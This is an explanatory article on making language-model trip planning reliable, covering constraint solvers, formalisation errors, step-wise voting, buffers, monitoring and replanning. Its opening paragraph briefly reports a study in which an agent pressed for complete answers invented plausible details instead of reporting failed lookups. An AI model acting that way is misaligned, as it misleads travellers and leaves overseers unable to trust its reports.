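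Suppose lookups fail for four of the Vienna plan's 40 claims. The plan's chance of success falls from 96% to 89%, which is still fairly good, but the friends won't know which four places to phone unless the agent reports the failures. Strict checks can make an agent less likely to report them. Jeong and colleagues found that an agent under pressure to give a complete answer tended to invent plausible details to fill the gaps, and did better when it could pass on partial findings marked as uncertain. The software that runs the lookups provides a more dependable record than the agent's account, because it can log every request that returned an error or no result.

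## Handing the planning to a constraint solver

A *constraint solver* is a program that searches for values meeting every encoded constraint, and it can often prove that none exist, whereas a validator can only accept or reject a finished plan. The language model translates the traveller's request into variables, such as the start time of each visit, and constraints on those variables, a step known as *formalisation*. The solver, rather than the model, then finds values for the variables, and the model turns them into a prose itinerary.

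### The four-museum day in notation

The museum day described earlier has four museums, all open from 10:00 to 14:00, with 90-minute visits and 20 minutes of travel between any two. Let a, b, c and d be the start times of the visits, in minutes after 10:00. The day then has 14 constraints.

| Rule | Notation | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| No visit starts before opening time | a ≥ 0, and likewise for b, c and d | 4 |
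| Every visit ends by closing time | a + 90 ≤ 240, and likewise for b, c and d | 4 |
| Two visits never overlap, and leave time for the journey | b ≥ a + 110 or a ≥ b + 110, and likewise for the other five pairs | 6 |

The second rule means that no visit can start after minute 150, which is 12:30.

A solver can prove that these constraints have no solution by making a choice and following it to a contradiction. Suppose visit A comes before visit B. Then b is at least 110, and a is at most 40 because b can't exceed 150. Visit C has three possible places:

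- After B, c would be at least 220, which is past the limit of 150.
- Between A and B, c would be at least 110, which pushes b to at least 220.
- Before A, a would be at least 110, but it can't exceed 40.

Putting B before A leads to the same contradictions. The proof covers every possible set of start times, whereas a language model that tries fifty schedules and fails has shown only that those fifty don't work.

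### Finding out what to give up

The proof doesn't involve museum D. It uses only nine of the 14 constraints: the opening and closing limits for A, B and C, and the three rules that keep those visits apart. If you remove any one of the nine, the other eight have a solution.

*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) formally defines such a set, known as an *irreducible infeasible subsystem*. Its constraints can't all hold together, but any smaller selection of them can. A program can find one by removing constraints one at a time and putting each back only if the remaining constraints no longer conflict.

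A language model can summarise the nine inequalities for the friends as "museums A, B and C don't all fit between 10:00 and 14:00". The friends can't change the opening hours, but they can drop a museum or shorten their visits. The choice is theirs because the inequalities don't show which change they would mind least.

One concession may not be enough. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes a widely used solver, notes that a problem can contain many such sets and that the one a program finds may not be the smallest. The museum day has four, one for each group of three museums. If the friends drop A, they still can't fit in B, C and D, so they would have to drop a second museum. They could instead keep all four by cutting every visit to 45 minutes and starting at 10:00, 11:05, 12:10 and 13:15.

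### SMT and mixed-integer programming

*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) is the problem of deciding whether any values make a set of logical formulas true, where the formulas can include arithmetic or other specialised notation. One part of an SMT solver chooses a side of each "or", such as which of two museums comes first. Another part checks whether the arithmetic allows that combination of choices. If it doesn't, the solver records the choices that clashed and avoids combining them again. It finally returns a set of values or reports that none exists. SMT suits rules with many alternatives and exceptions.

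*Mixed-integer programming* works with linear equations and inequalities, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and looks for the solution with the best score, such as the lowest price. It has no "or", so the rule for museums A and B needs an extra variable y, which is 1 if A comes first and 0 if B does:

b ≥ a + 110 − 260(1 − y) and a ≥ b + 110 − 260y.

If y is 1, the first inequality takes effect, and the second is always true because the start times differ by at most 150 minutes. The solver first lets y take fractional values, which makes the problem easier and gives a limit on how good any solution can be. It then tries y = 0 and y = 1 separately and abandons any branch whose limit is worse than the best solution found so far.

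### The first strong results on TravelPlanner

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied SMT to the TravelPlanner benchmark in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*. In their system, a language model first lists, in ordinary language, the steps for encoding a request, such as "the first journey is on the first day and the last journey is on the last day". The model then turns each step into code, which looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and passes the constraints to the solver Z3. The prompt includes three worked examples. From one about a three-day trip to one city, the model could work out that a five-day trip to two cities needs a third journey on some day in between.

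The table shows the results on the 1,000 requests in the test set. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Requests with a plan | Requests with a correct plan | Correct among plans returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.4% | 93.9% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 91.5% | 90.2% | 99% |
| Mistral-Large | 69.9% | 67.8% | 97% |

OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model at the time, passed 10.0% of the smaller validation set when it wrote the plans directly, even with all the necessary facts in its prompt. With the solver, Mistral-Large often produced no plan, but nearly all the plans it did produce were correct.

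These scores are also well above the 52.7% that *HiMAP-Travel* reported. One reason is that TravelPlanner uses the same types of constraint throughout, and the prompts contained hand-written code for almost all of them. When another model reworded the prompts, GPT-4's score on the validation set fell from 93.3% to 86.7%, so the exact wording had only a small effect.

Hao and colleagues also tested impossible trip requests. Z3 returned the conflicting constraints, and the model used them to suggest a change. In one case there was no flight between St. Petersburg and Rockford, so the model looked up which cities did have flights and proposed one of those. The researchers ran 39 such requests with simulated travellers, most of whom refused to change one requirement, such as the budget or the airline. The system reached a workable trip within ten rounds in 78.6% of cases on average, compared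 with 63.7% when the model didn't receive the solver's reasons. A version without a solver reached 25.2%, but it had only one round. Travellers who refused to raise their budget were the hardest to satisfy, with a success rate of 59.0%, and some of them may have wanted a trip that no other change could make affordable.

### Writing four functions for a fixed search engine

A general-purpose solver is a poor fit for a road network with hundreds of thousands of junctions. Elmahallawy and Eldawy (2026), in *CRAFT*, instead built one search program for routes and had a language model write only the parts that change from request to request. In their main example, a driver whose electric car is at 10% charge wants to stop at a park with a playground and then at a Thai restaurant. The model writes four short functions:

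- The first sets the starting situation: the driver's location, the charge left, and no stops visited.
- The second works out the situation after driving along one road. It subtracts the road's length from the car's range, rejects the move if the range falls below zero, refills the battery at a charging station, and counts a stop if the road leads to the right kind of place.
- The third compares two ways of reaching the same junction, so that the program can discard one that is longer and leaves less charge.
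- The fourth recognises a finished trip, with the driver at the destination and every stop visited.

The search program always extends the shortest partial route first. The language model never proposes a route, so it cannot invent a road or a restaurant.

The main test had 1,000 requests on a map of Southern California. For comparison, the researchers also ran the same models without a solver, and an earlier system, *LLMAP* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2025). In LLMAP, the model extracts the types of stop and their order, then passes them to a search algorithm with fixed rules.

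| Model | Model alone | LLMAP | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5% | 42.1% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 20.0% | 42.0% | 91.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.0% | 40.8% | 82.4% |

Most of the gap between LLMAP and CRAFT comes from the range of constraints each can handle. LLMAP cannot represent a battery, so it solved only the 92 electric-car requests that needed no charging stop. On another 1,000 requests modelled on LLMAP's own benchmark, it answered 75% to 78% correctly, compared with 76% to 92% for CRAFT.

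With GPT-4.1, CRAFT returned 901 routes in the main test, and 886 of them (98%) met every constraint. Its reports that no route existed were much less reliable. It correctly rejected 48 of the 50 impossible requests, but it also rejected 26 possible ones, so only 65% of its rejections were right. Even an exhaustive search can wrongly report that no route exists if the model has misread the request or written a function that discards good routes.

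### How long the search takes

Solvers avoid checking most possible orders of a trip's stops, but some problems still take too long. Hao and colleagues found that Z3 took an average of 38 seconds on the validation requests it solved and exceeded a 30-minute limit on 1.3% of all 1,180 requests. They expect a mixed-integer solver to be faster when all the constraints are linear.

A better search method can help without any change to the translation. Elmahallawy and Eldawy changed the program to explore roads leading towards the destination first. On 200 long electric-car trips across California, the median search time fell from about three seconds to half a second. With GPT-4.1's functions, the share of successful searches rose from 75.0% to 92.5% because fewer reached the 15-minute limit.

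### What the guarantee covers

If a correctly built solver returns a plan, the plan meets every constraint as encoded, given the data supplied. If it reports that no plan exists, no plan meets those constraints with those data. If it runs out of time before doing either, such a plan may or may not exist.

A solver guarantees that the plan fits the data it receives, but not that the data is correct. A solver given the old 17:30 time for the last ropeway on Miyajima will schedule the sunset hike, and its proof will be valid. If a solver draws the Vienna plan's 40 critical claims from a database in which 0.5% of entries are wrong, the plan's items won't conflict with each other, but the chance that all 40 claims are true is only 82%.

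The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the traveller wanted that the encoding left out. The museum constraints, for example, restrict when visits can happen but don't require any. If visits were optional, an empty itinerary would satisfy all the constraints.

Yuan and colleagues tried an SMT solver on errands in 27 cities. They encoded the time limit, the order of the errands and the opening hours as constraints. The solver tended to send the traveller straight from start to finish, which broke no rules but completed only 13.9% of the errands. When they added a constraint that the errands be completed, the solver's routes completed all of them but violated about 60% of the ordering requirements. They attribute these violations to conflicts between the constraints.

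That explanation is incomplete, because a solver that receives conflicting constraints should report that no solution exists, not return a route that breaks some of them. The first version also broke opening hours in 11.1% of cases, which shouldn't be possible if those hours were encoded as strict rules. The encoding was probably loose or faulty, so the experiment is weak evidence about solvers in general. The point about missing wishes still holds, and the usual remedy is to give the solver something to maximise. If the friends ask for as many museums as possible, the solver will schedule two.

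### Vague preferences

Maximising an objective requires numbers, which people rarely provide. In *LLMAP*, the model converts the request into one weight for the quality of the stops and another for the distance. Models were nearly perfect at identifying the types of stop and their order but less accurate with the weights. For a traveller who is "in a hurry", the weight on distance might be anything from 0.7 to 0.9. The models could distinguish low, medium and high preferences, but their estimates hardly varied within each range.

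The model also misread some phrases. One user asked the system to "quickly find" a route, and the model took this as a preference for a fast route. The user could correct the mistake in conversation, but only after noticing it.

CRAFT avoids weights by treating every requirement as strict. Elmahallawy and Eldawy consider this a limitation, because running out of charge is much worse than missing a stop. They want the solver to drop the least important requirement first when it can't meet them all, which would again require someone to rank the requirements.

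### How mistakes in translation add up

Translation errors compound the way factual errors do. If a request has 12 constraints and the model encodes each correctly 98% of the time, independently, the whole encoding is right 0.98¹² = 78% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require encoding each constraint correctly about 99.6% of the time. A solver still leaves fewer chances for error, because the model translates the 12 constraints only once and a database supplies the facts.

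*SemOPT* (2026) distinguishes *syntactic* errors from *semantic* ones. A syntactic error is visible because it stops the code from running or makes the solver report that the problem has no solution. With a semantic error, the code runs but solves the wrong problem.

The museum day shows how easily a semantic error can go unnoticed. Suppose the model mistakes the 14:00 closing time for the latest time a visit can start, and writes a ≤ 240 instead of a + 90 ≤ 240. Asked for as many museums as possible, the solver schedules three, at 10:00, 11:50 and 13:40. The last visit ends at 15:10, over an hour after the museum closes. A plan can sometimes satisfy a missing constraint by luck, but a solver that maximises something will often choose a plan that violates it, because doing so allows a higher score.

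Fixing syntax errors in an encoding can introduce errors that a syntax checker doesn't catch. *ChinaTravel* (2024), a benchmark with more varied requests than TravelPlanner, had models correct their encodings until they passed a syntax checker. This reduced syntax errors, but partly because several models dropped constraints. The benchmark's own solver-based planner passed 52.6%, 37.0% and 23.3% of requests on three sets of tasks, and it did better when given correct encodings. Rewording a request can also change its encoding. *When Words Change the Model* (2025) found that models encode familiar problems well but are easily misled by a new description of the same problem.

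### One added sentence

Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, measured the effect of adding a single constraint to a planning puzzle. They added a one-sentence constraint to each of 100 Blocksworld puzzles and 100 puzzles about finding a coin in a house. One example was that whenever the red block moves, the yellow block must move immediately afterwards. The models either wrote a plan directly or translated the puzzle into a formal language for a solver.

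The added sentence often halved the success rate with both methods. Even Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model tested, lost around 30%. Some added sentences require the model to define something that wasn't in the original puzzle. For instance, to encode a rule that no stack may be more than one block high, it may need to define height. When the models could revise their code up to three times using error messages, most of the remaining errors were semantic.

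Direct planning did better than translation overall. Translation held up better when the puzzles grew to 50 blocks or used meaningless names, but this advantage disappeared once the extra sentence was added. Hao and colleagues got results more favourable to solvers, probably because their prompts included examples of most of the constraints the model would need.

A correct plan can also come from a wrong encoding. Huang, Mohan and colleagues inspected 20 samples, found no such case, and concluded that the problem was negligible. With so few samples, though, the true rate could be above 10%.

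### When translation makes checking worse

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested translation as a way to check existing plans. A language model converted a plan for a small puzzle into a formal description of its states and actions, along with the condition that the plan eventually reaches the goal. A program called a model checker then determined whether the condition held. The researchers also asked each language model to judge the plans directly.

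| Model | Accuracy with translation | Translations the checker couldn't use | Accuracy of direct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.1% | 34.6% | 80.4% |

The second column leaves out the unusable translations. If they count as failures, accuracy with translation falls to 89% for GPT-5 and 34% for GPT-4o, so both models were better at judging the plans directly than at translating them. Some of GPT-5's formal descriptions also passed verification without fully reflecting the original plan, so the proof applied to a different plan.

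These puzzles were small enough for GPT-5 to judge almost perfectly, so translation could improve the results only slightly. A solver or model checker is more useful on problems that models handle badly, such as the hard shared-resource projects described earlier.

### Ways to check the translation

One way to check a formula is to translate it back into English. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translated 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules into formulas, then back into English, then into formulas again. An SMT solver found the first and last formulas equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. After a repair step in which Claude identified the faulty translation, the figure rose to between 85% and 95%.

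Agreement between the formulas is only modest evidence that they are right. A separate language model compared the original rules with the English versions and found a serious change of meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. In the museum example, the wrong formula passes because a ≤ 240 becomes "every visit must start by 14:00", which becomes a ≤ 240 again. The English version is still useful, because the friends can read it and see that it isn't what they meant.

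Another method is to test the encoding on specific cases. In *VeriSimpl* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026), the solver generates examples that lie just within a constraint, exactly on its limit and just beyond it. The language model then judges from the original request whether each example should be allowed. For the faulty museum rule, the solver would produce a visit starting at exactly 14:00, and the model would only have to recognise that a 90-minute visit cannot start at closing time.

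With GPT-4o, this method raised average accuracy across four sets of problems from 56.6% to 65.5%. Of the encodings that passed every test, 91.5% were correct, but only about a third of the correct encodings passed every test. With DeepSeek-R1, passing every test was a weaker sign of correctness, as 78.5% of those encodings were correct, compared with 72.8% overall. Three of the four sets have fewer than 100 problems, so these averages are rough.

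Testing on cases fails when the model makes the same mistake in judging the examples as it did in writing the code. It also can't reveal a missing constraint, because the solver builds its examples from the constraints in the code. *TriVAL* (2026) therefore starts with the request. Before writing any formulas, the system lists the facts, the requirements and any ambiguous phrases, and records which meaning it has chosen for each phrase. For the museum day, the list would include whether 14:00 is closing time or last admission, which the friends could settle in a few seconds.

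## Splitting a task into small steps and voting on each

Voting on each small step makes it more reliable before the next one depends on it, whereas solvers and validators deal with a whole plan at once. A model answers the same small question several times, and the system keeps the answer that wins a vote. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method to get more than a million consecutive correct steps from a small model.

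### Voting until one answer leads by k

Meyerson and colleagues kept sampling answers to each step until one had k more votes than any other, rather than taking a majority vote over a fixed number of answers. If the first k answers agree, voting stops, so only disputed steps need more.

Let p be the chance that a single vote is right. Assume that votes are independent and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes of its own, so that exact sequence of votes has probability pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The winning sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever w is. Since every winning sequence has one mirror image, the right answer wins with probability

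1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The chance of completing the whole task without an error is this probability raised to the power of the number of steps. The table shows the results when each vote is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required | Chance that a wrong answer wins a step | Chance of a million correct steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | almost 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | almost 0 | 2.04 |
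| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

The assumption about wrong votes is pessimistic, because wrong votes that scatter over several answers rarely build up a lead.

### The cost in model calls

In this example, each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds of a correct step by 99, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A lead of 4 is enough for a million steps, and a lead of 5 gives a 90% chance of completing a billion. The total number of calls therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

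The number of votes needed at each step depends heavily on how often a single vote is right. For a 90% chance of getting a million steps all correct, a model that is right 90% of the time needs the winning answer to lead by 8 votes, which takes about 10 votes per step. A model that is right 60% of the time needs a lead of 40, which takes about 200 votes per step. At 50%, no lead helps, and below 50%, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

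The savings also depend on keeping the steps small. If a model is 99% accurate per step, a call that produces 100 steps gets them all right only 37% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call, because fully correct answers become too rare to win the vote.

### Twenty disks and a million moves

The test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Cognizant, whose lab led the work, says in its summary *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 had failed completely beyond about eight disks.

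Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a procedure for finding the next move. The model replied with its move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt. The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, because its low price mattered more than a slightly lower error rate. Its error rate was on the order of one in 1,000, so a single pass through the puzzle without voting would have contained about a thousand wrong moves. With a required lead of 3 votes, the system used at least 3.1 million calls and completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

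The system also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Around 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong. In one wrong reply, the model considered moving disk 2 out from under disk 1, found three possible moves instead of the one described in the instructions, and repeated its reasoning until it reached the length limit.

Discarding long or badly formatted replies barely lowered the average error rate, because such replies were rare, but it made the votes more independent. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole puzzle. When the researchers accepted long replies and repaired faulty formatting, both votes were wrong much more often.

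One move took 18 votes to decide. In the wrong replies, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top, and put disk 13 on it. Replies counted as votes for the same answer only if both the move and the resulting position matched exactly. The wrong replies made the same move but wrote disk 13 at different ends of the list, so their votes were split. If only the moves had been compared, the wrong answer would have come closer to winning.

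The researchers acknowledge that a short program can solve this puzzle, so the experiment is useful only as a test of how reliably a model follows instructions. Starting each call afresh probably helped too, since majority voting improved results only marginally in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, where the model continued a growing conversation.

### When a single hard step blocks the task

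The same method failed on a much shorter puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026). In this puzzle, n red and n blue pieces on a single row have to change sides by sliding or jumping forwards. It takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 with 13 pieces of each colour. The prompt again contained a winning strategy, and each call covered one move. The table shows the share of runs that solved the puzzle. In the voting column, an answer needed a lead of 3 votes to be chosen.

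| Model | Pieces of each colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

Length can't explain these results, because GPT-5.2 with voting always failed with 15 pieces of each colour but nearly always succeeded with 16. The model got a few moves wrong more than half the time and was almost perfect on the rest. If a model is right 40% of the time on a move, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time when winning requires a lead of 3 votes, and only 2% of the time when it requires a lead of 10.

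o4-mini made most of its errors when writing down the new position, not when choosing the move. It tended to leave out a piece when copying a long row of identical red ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the pieces might prevent this. The hard moves also differed between models, so a mixed group of models might get past some of them.

The paper's own method, LEAD, asks the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the answers agree. Otherwise, it asks the model to write out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and also from the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made. Each remaining sequence counts as a vote on the current move, and voting continues until one answer leads by 3.

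Starting earlier helps because a move that is hard as the first item in an answer can be easy as the third. With 15 pieces of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when its sequence began with that move, 74% when it began one move earlier and 100% when it began two moves earlier. Combining sequences from different starting points was the most important part of the method. Without it, o4-mini solved 4% of puzzles with 12 pieces of each colour and none with 13.

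LEAD's extra reliability requires more tokens: with 13 pieces of each colour, o4-mini used about 7 million per attempt, or 36,000 per move, compared with 1.5 million per attempt for ordinary voting. LEAD can also accept a wrong move if every initial answer makes the same mistake. This happened often enough on the largest puzzles that the researchers raised the number of initial answers to 70.

### Votes that share a false belief

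Voting would improve the Vienna plan only to the extent that the model's errors are random. With 98% accuracy on each of its 40 critical claims, the plan has a 45% chance of success. The voting formula assumes that every claim has the same 2% chance of a random slip. In that case, voting on each claim until one answer leads by 2 would raise the plan's chance of success to 98% and take about 83 short questions. If half of the errors are random and the model repeats the other half every time, voting can raise it to 67% at most. If the model always gets the same 2% of facts wrong, voting leaves it at 45%.

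The evidence suggests that fixed errors are common in strong models. In Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra was usually either consistently right or consistently wrong on a question, so repeating questions would have corrected very little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in rough numerical estimates. A model's repeated answers to a question varied independently around a shared error, so 30 of them were typically worth no more than 1.3 independent answers.

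*Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of votes grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the share of cases in which each vote is more likely to be wrong than right. For example, a model that learned the outdated 17:30 time for the last ropeway on Miyajima would probably choose it in almost every vote, and the near-unanimous result would look like strong confirmation.

Taking votes from different models has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting provides no way to identify which one.

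Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a vote can't choose an answer that none of the models gave. All 67 models in that study failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. The average similarity between pairs of models doesn't reveal this limit, and predictions based on it underestimated the rate of shared failure by more than half.

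Disagreement between votes is still a useful warning. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran agents three times on each task. Taking the majority answer gained at most two percentage points, but answering only when all three runs agreed gained 6 to 14 points for three of the four models. Under that rule, the agents answered only 54% to 62% of the tasks. The friends could similarly phone to check any opening time on which repeated answers differ. They would still miss errors that every answer shares, and in that study 5.5% to 10% of tasks produced consistent wrong answers.

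### Whole plans and questions with several right answers

Voting on complete plans fails for a different reason. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) tested this by having a model write five plans for each Blocksworld problem and selecting the most common one. For most problems, all five plans were different, so the choice was random, and the results were generally worse than with a single plan. A vote on a critic's verdict, as in the study by Bohnet and colleagues, doesn't have this problem because there are only two possible answers.

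Even a single step in a trip can have many good answers. If 60% of the votes for when to visit an abbey are split evenly among six workable times and the other 40% go to one unworkable time, the unworkable time will usually win. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with computer programs, which can be correct in many forms. Voting among five answers raised scores by only 2.0 percentage points on one programming test and 0.5 on a test of calling software functions.

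A model can compare plans by their contents instead of requiring an exact match. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023), a model reads all the answers and picks the one most consistent with the others. If the answers are lists, this could be the one whose entries appear most often. This method might find a typical itinerary, which can still contain a common mistake.

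Building a new plan from the most popular entries is riskier. Suppose three drafts of the Vienna trip are each within the €1,600 budget. One has the expensive hotel and opera seats, another has the expensive hotel and dinner, and the last has the expensive opera seats and dinner. Each expensive option appears in two of the three drafts, so a vote on each item selects all three options, and the combined plan can exceed the budget.

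### Finding steps small enough to vote on

Voting on one item at a time, with the remaining budget in every prompt, would prevent that overspending. But each prompt would also need everything else that affects the choice. In the Tower of Hanoi, the positions of 20 disks, the previous move and the rules are enough. To choose Saturday's lunch, a model needs to know where the friends are, how much money they have left, what they have booked and what they still want to see. If the prompt leaves out a booking, the model can make the same mistake in every vote.

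Someone also has to choose the steps and their order. Meyerson and colleagues supplied a procedure that led to the solution, but finding a good order is a large part of planning a trip. If the system votes on the Melk visit before it considers the opera, it may unanimously choose Saturday afternoon, which clashes with the opera. Looking eight moves ahead might reveal that clash, but it probably wouldn't reveal that Thursday's hotel will leave too little money for Sunday. LEAD also never revises a move it has accepted.

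A model can sometimes find the steps itself. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini split multiplication problems into simpler ones and vote on both the splits and the answers. The model solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Multiplication is easy to split, though, because one partial product doesn't restrict the others. The researchers expect open-ended planning to be harder, since its steps vary in difficulty and may involve uncertainty that more votes can't remove.

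Some parts of trip planning do suit voting. Copying a price from a search result has one right answer and needs only a few lines of context. In one *DeepPlanning* run, an agent wrote ¥150 instead of ¥100. If such errors are random, two or three votes would remove most of them, although a program that copies the price directly would use less compute and wouldn't make them.

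## Slack, monitoring and repair

Lookups, solvers and votes are meant to make every part of a plan correct. A plan can still work with some wrong parts if it has spare time or money, or if someone notices the errors early enough to change the rest of the plan.

### Buffers and fallbacks

Suppose a journey has three connections and the traveller makes each one 90% of the time. If delays are independent, the traveller makes all three 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. If longer buffers raise the chance of making each connection to 99%, the chance of making all three rises to 97%.

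The extra time needed depends on how delays are distributed. Suppose every extra 20 minutes of buffer cuts the chance of missing a connection to a tenth of what it was, so that a 20-minute buffer gives a 90% chance of making each connection and a 40-minute buffer gives 99%. Moving from 20 to 40 minutes then adds an hour over the three connections. A further hour would only raise the chance of making all three from 97% to 99.7%. Trains can also be cancelled, and buffers of this length don't cover that.

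A fallback can cover a cancellation. If a later train would also get the traveller there 90% of the time, and the two trains fail independently, the step works 99% of the time. But trains on one line share causes of failure. If strikes that stop both trains account for three percentage points of each train's 10% failure rate, the step works only about 96.5% of the time. A bus would be a better fallback than a second train.

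In the Saturday plan simulated earlier, the friends leave the abbey at 16:15 and take the 18:05 train, which is too late for the opera. If trains run every hour, the 17:05 would arrive in time, but no later train would. Cutting the visit by half an hour would let them take the 16:05 and have the 17:05 as a backup. They would see less of the abbey and probably have a long wait in Vienna.

Spare money makes errors harmless instead of rarer. If an extra €500 covered any errors in the six prices, the Vienna plan would have 34 critical claims instead of 40. At 98% accuracy per claim, its chance of success would rise from 45% to 50%. If the friends were also willing to miss any sight or restaurant that turned out to be closed, the ten opening hours would no longer be critical either, and the chance would rise to 62%.

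### What a refundable booking changes

If a booking is refundable, an error that would otherwise have ruined the trip may only take the time needed to book again. Booking the hotel in Naples, Florida, is a serious mistake mainly because the traveller can't get a refund.

Suppose the Vienna hotel costs €450 without refunds and €500 with free cancellation. On average, the refundable rate is cheaper only if the chance of cancelling is above 10%. The friends might still pay the extra €50 even if the chance is lower, because losing €450 of a €1,600 budget could end the trip.

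A refund helps only if someone finds the error before the cancellation deadline. It also can't replace something scarce, such as the last two seats at the opera.

### Comparing each step with what should have happened

Monitoring means stating what should be true after each step, comparing that with what happened, and stopping at the first mismatch. After booking the hotel, for example, the agent should have a confirmation for two people in Vienna from Thursday to Sunday. If the confirmation shows the following weekend and the agent carries on, it may book flights and opera seats for the wrong dates too. Stopping early matters because agents rarely recover from their mistakes without help.

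In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) built this check into agents that work in simulated homes and laboratories. The agent writes a batch of up to five actions and briefly describes the result it expects from each. After each action, a checker compares the description with the actual result. If they don't match, the agent discards the remaining actions and plans again from the current situation. It skips the check for actions that only gather information, because it can't predict their results.

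In one case, an agent tried to put a cup into a closed oven. Without the check, it went on to switch the oven on, wait and look at the result, although the cup was still outside. With the check, it stopped after the failed move and opened the oven.

The table shows average scores out of 100.

| How the agent acts | ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | ScienceWorld (experiments in text) | EB-Habitat (household tasks with images) |
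|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 88.8 | 89.4 | 66.9 |
| Batches without checks | 83.6 | 82.6 | 56.6 |
| Batches with checks | 88.6 | 88.9 | 67.8 |

Checking raised the scores of batched agents by 5 to 11 points. With checking, they weren't noticeably better than agents that looked at the result of every action before choosing the next, but they used 29% to 35% fewer tokens, weighted by price.

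Stopping only when the environment reported a failure scored about four points lower on ALFWorld and five points lower on ScienceWorld. Booking sites also leave some errors unreported, since they flag an invalid card number but not a booking in the wrong city.

The checker was nearly always right when the results were in text. With images, it agreed with human labels in 202 of 232 easy cases (87%), where the action had failed and nothing had changed. It agreed in 44 of 68 hard cases (65%), where the action had changed something and the checker had to decide whether it was the expected change. With only 68 hard cases, the true rate for them could be from about 53% to 76%.

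A booking in the wrong city can be hard to detect because the booking itself succeeded. Confirmations are usually text, and a text checker that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning might accept "hotel booked in Naples, Florida" as a match for "hotel booked in Naples, Italy". A program that compares the city, dates and number of guests separately would be safer.

Zhu and colleagues point out that a check made after an action can't reverse it. Such a check can prevent the next booking, but a non-refundable payment needs to be checked before it is made.

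### Three ways to revise a plan

When a check fails or an airline cancels a flight, someone has to revise the plan. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, compared three methods on trips adapted from TREK:

- **Replanning** starts again. A language model extracts the traveller's requirements, and a constraint solver builds a new itinerary without trying to keep the old one.
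- **Repair** uses no language model. A program called IPyHOPPER divides the accepted itinerary into tasks and subtasks, finds the action that no longer works and replaces the subtask around it. If the result doesn't fit, the program goes back and replaces a larger part.
- **Editing** has a language model add, replace or delete individual items, with a limited number of rounds to correct the result.

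The first test had 500 trips that each lost one flight, hotel or attraction. Of these trips, 375 had a valid revision. In the other 125, the traveller had insisted on a hotel that was no longer available, so the right response was to report the conflict. The second test had 200 trips that each lost two or three items at once, and all 200 trips could be revised.

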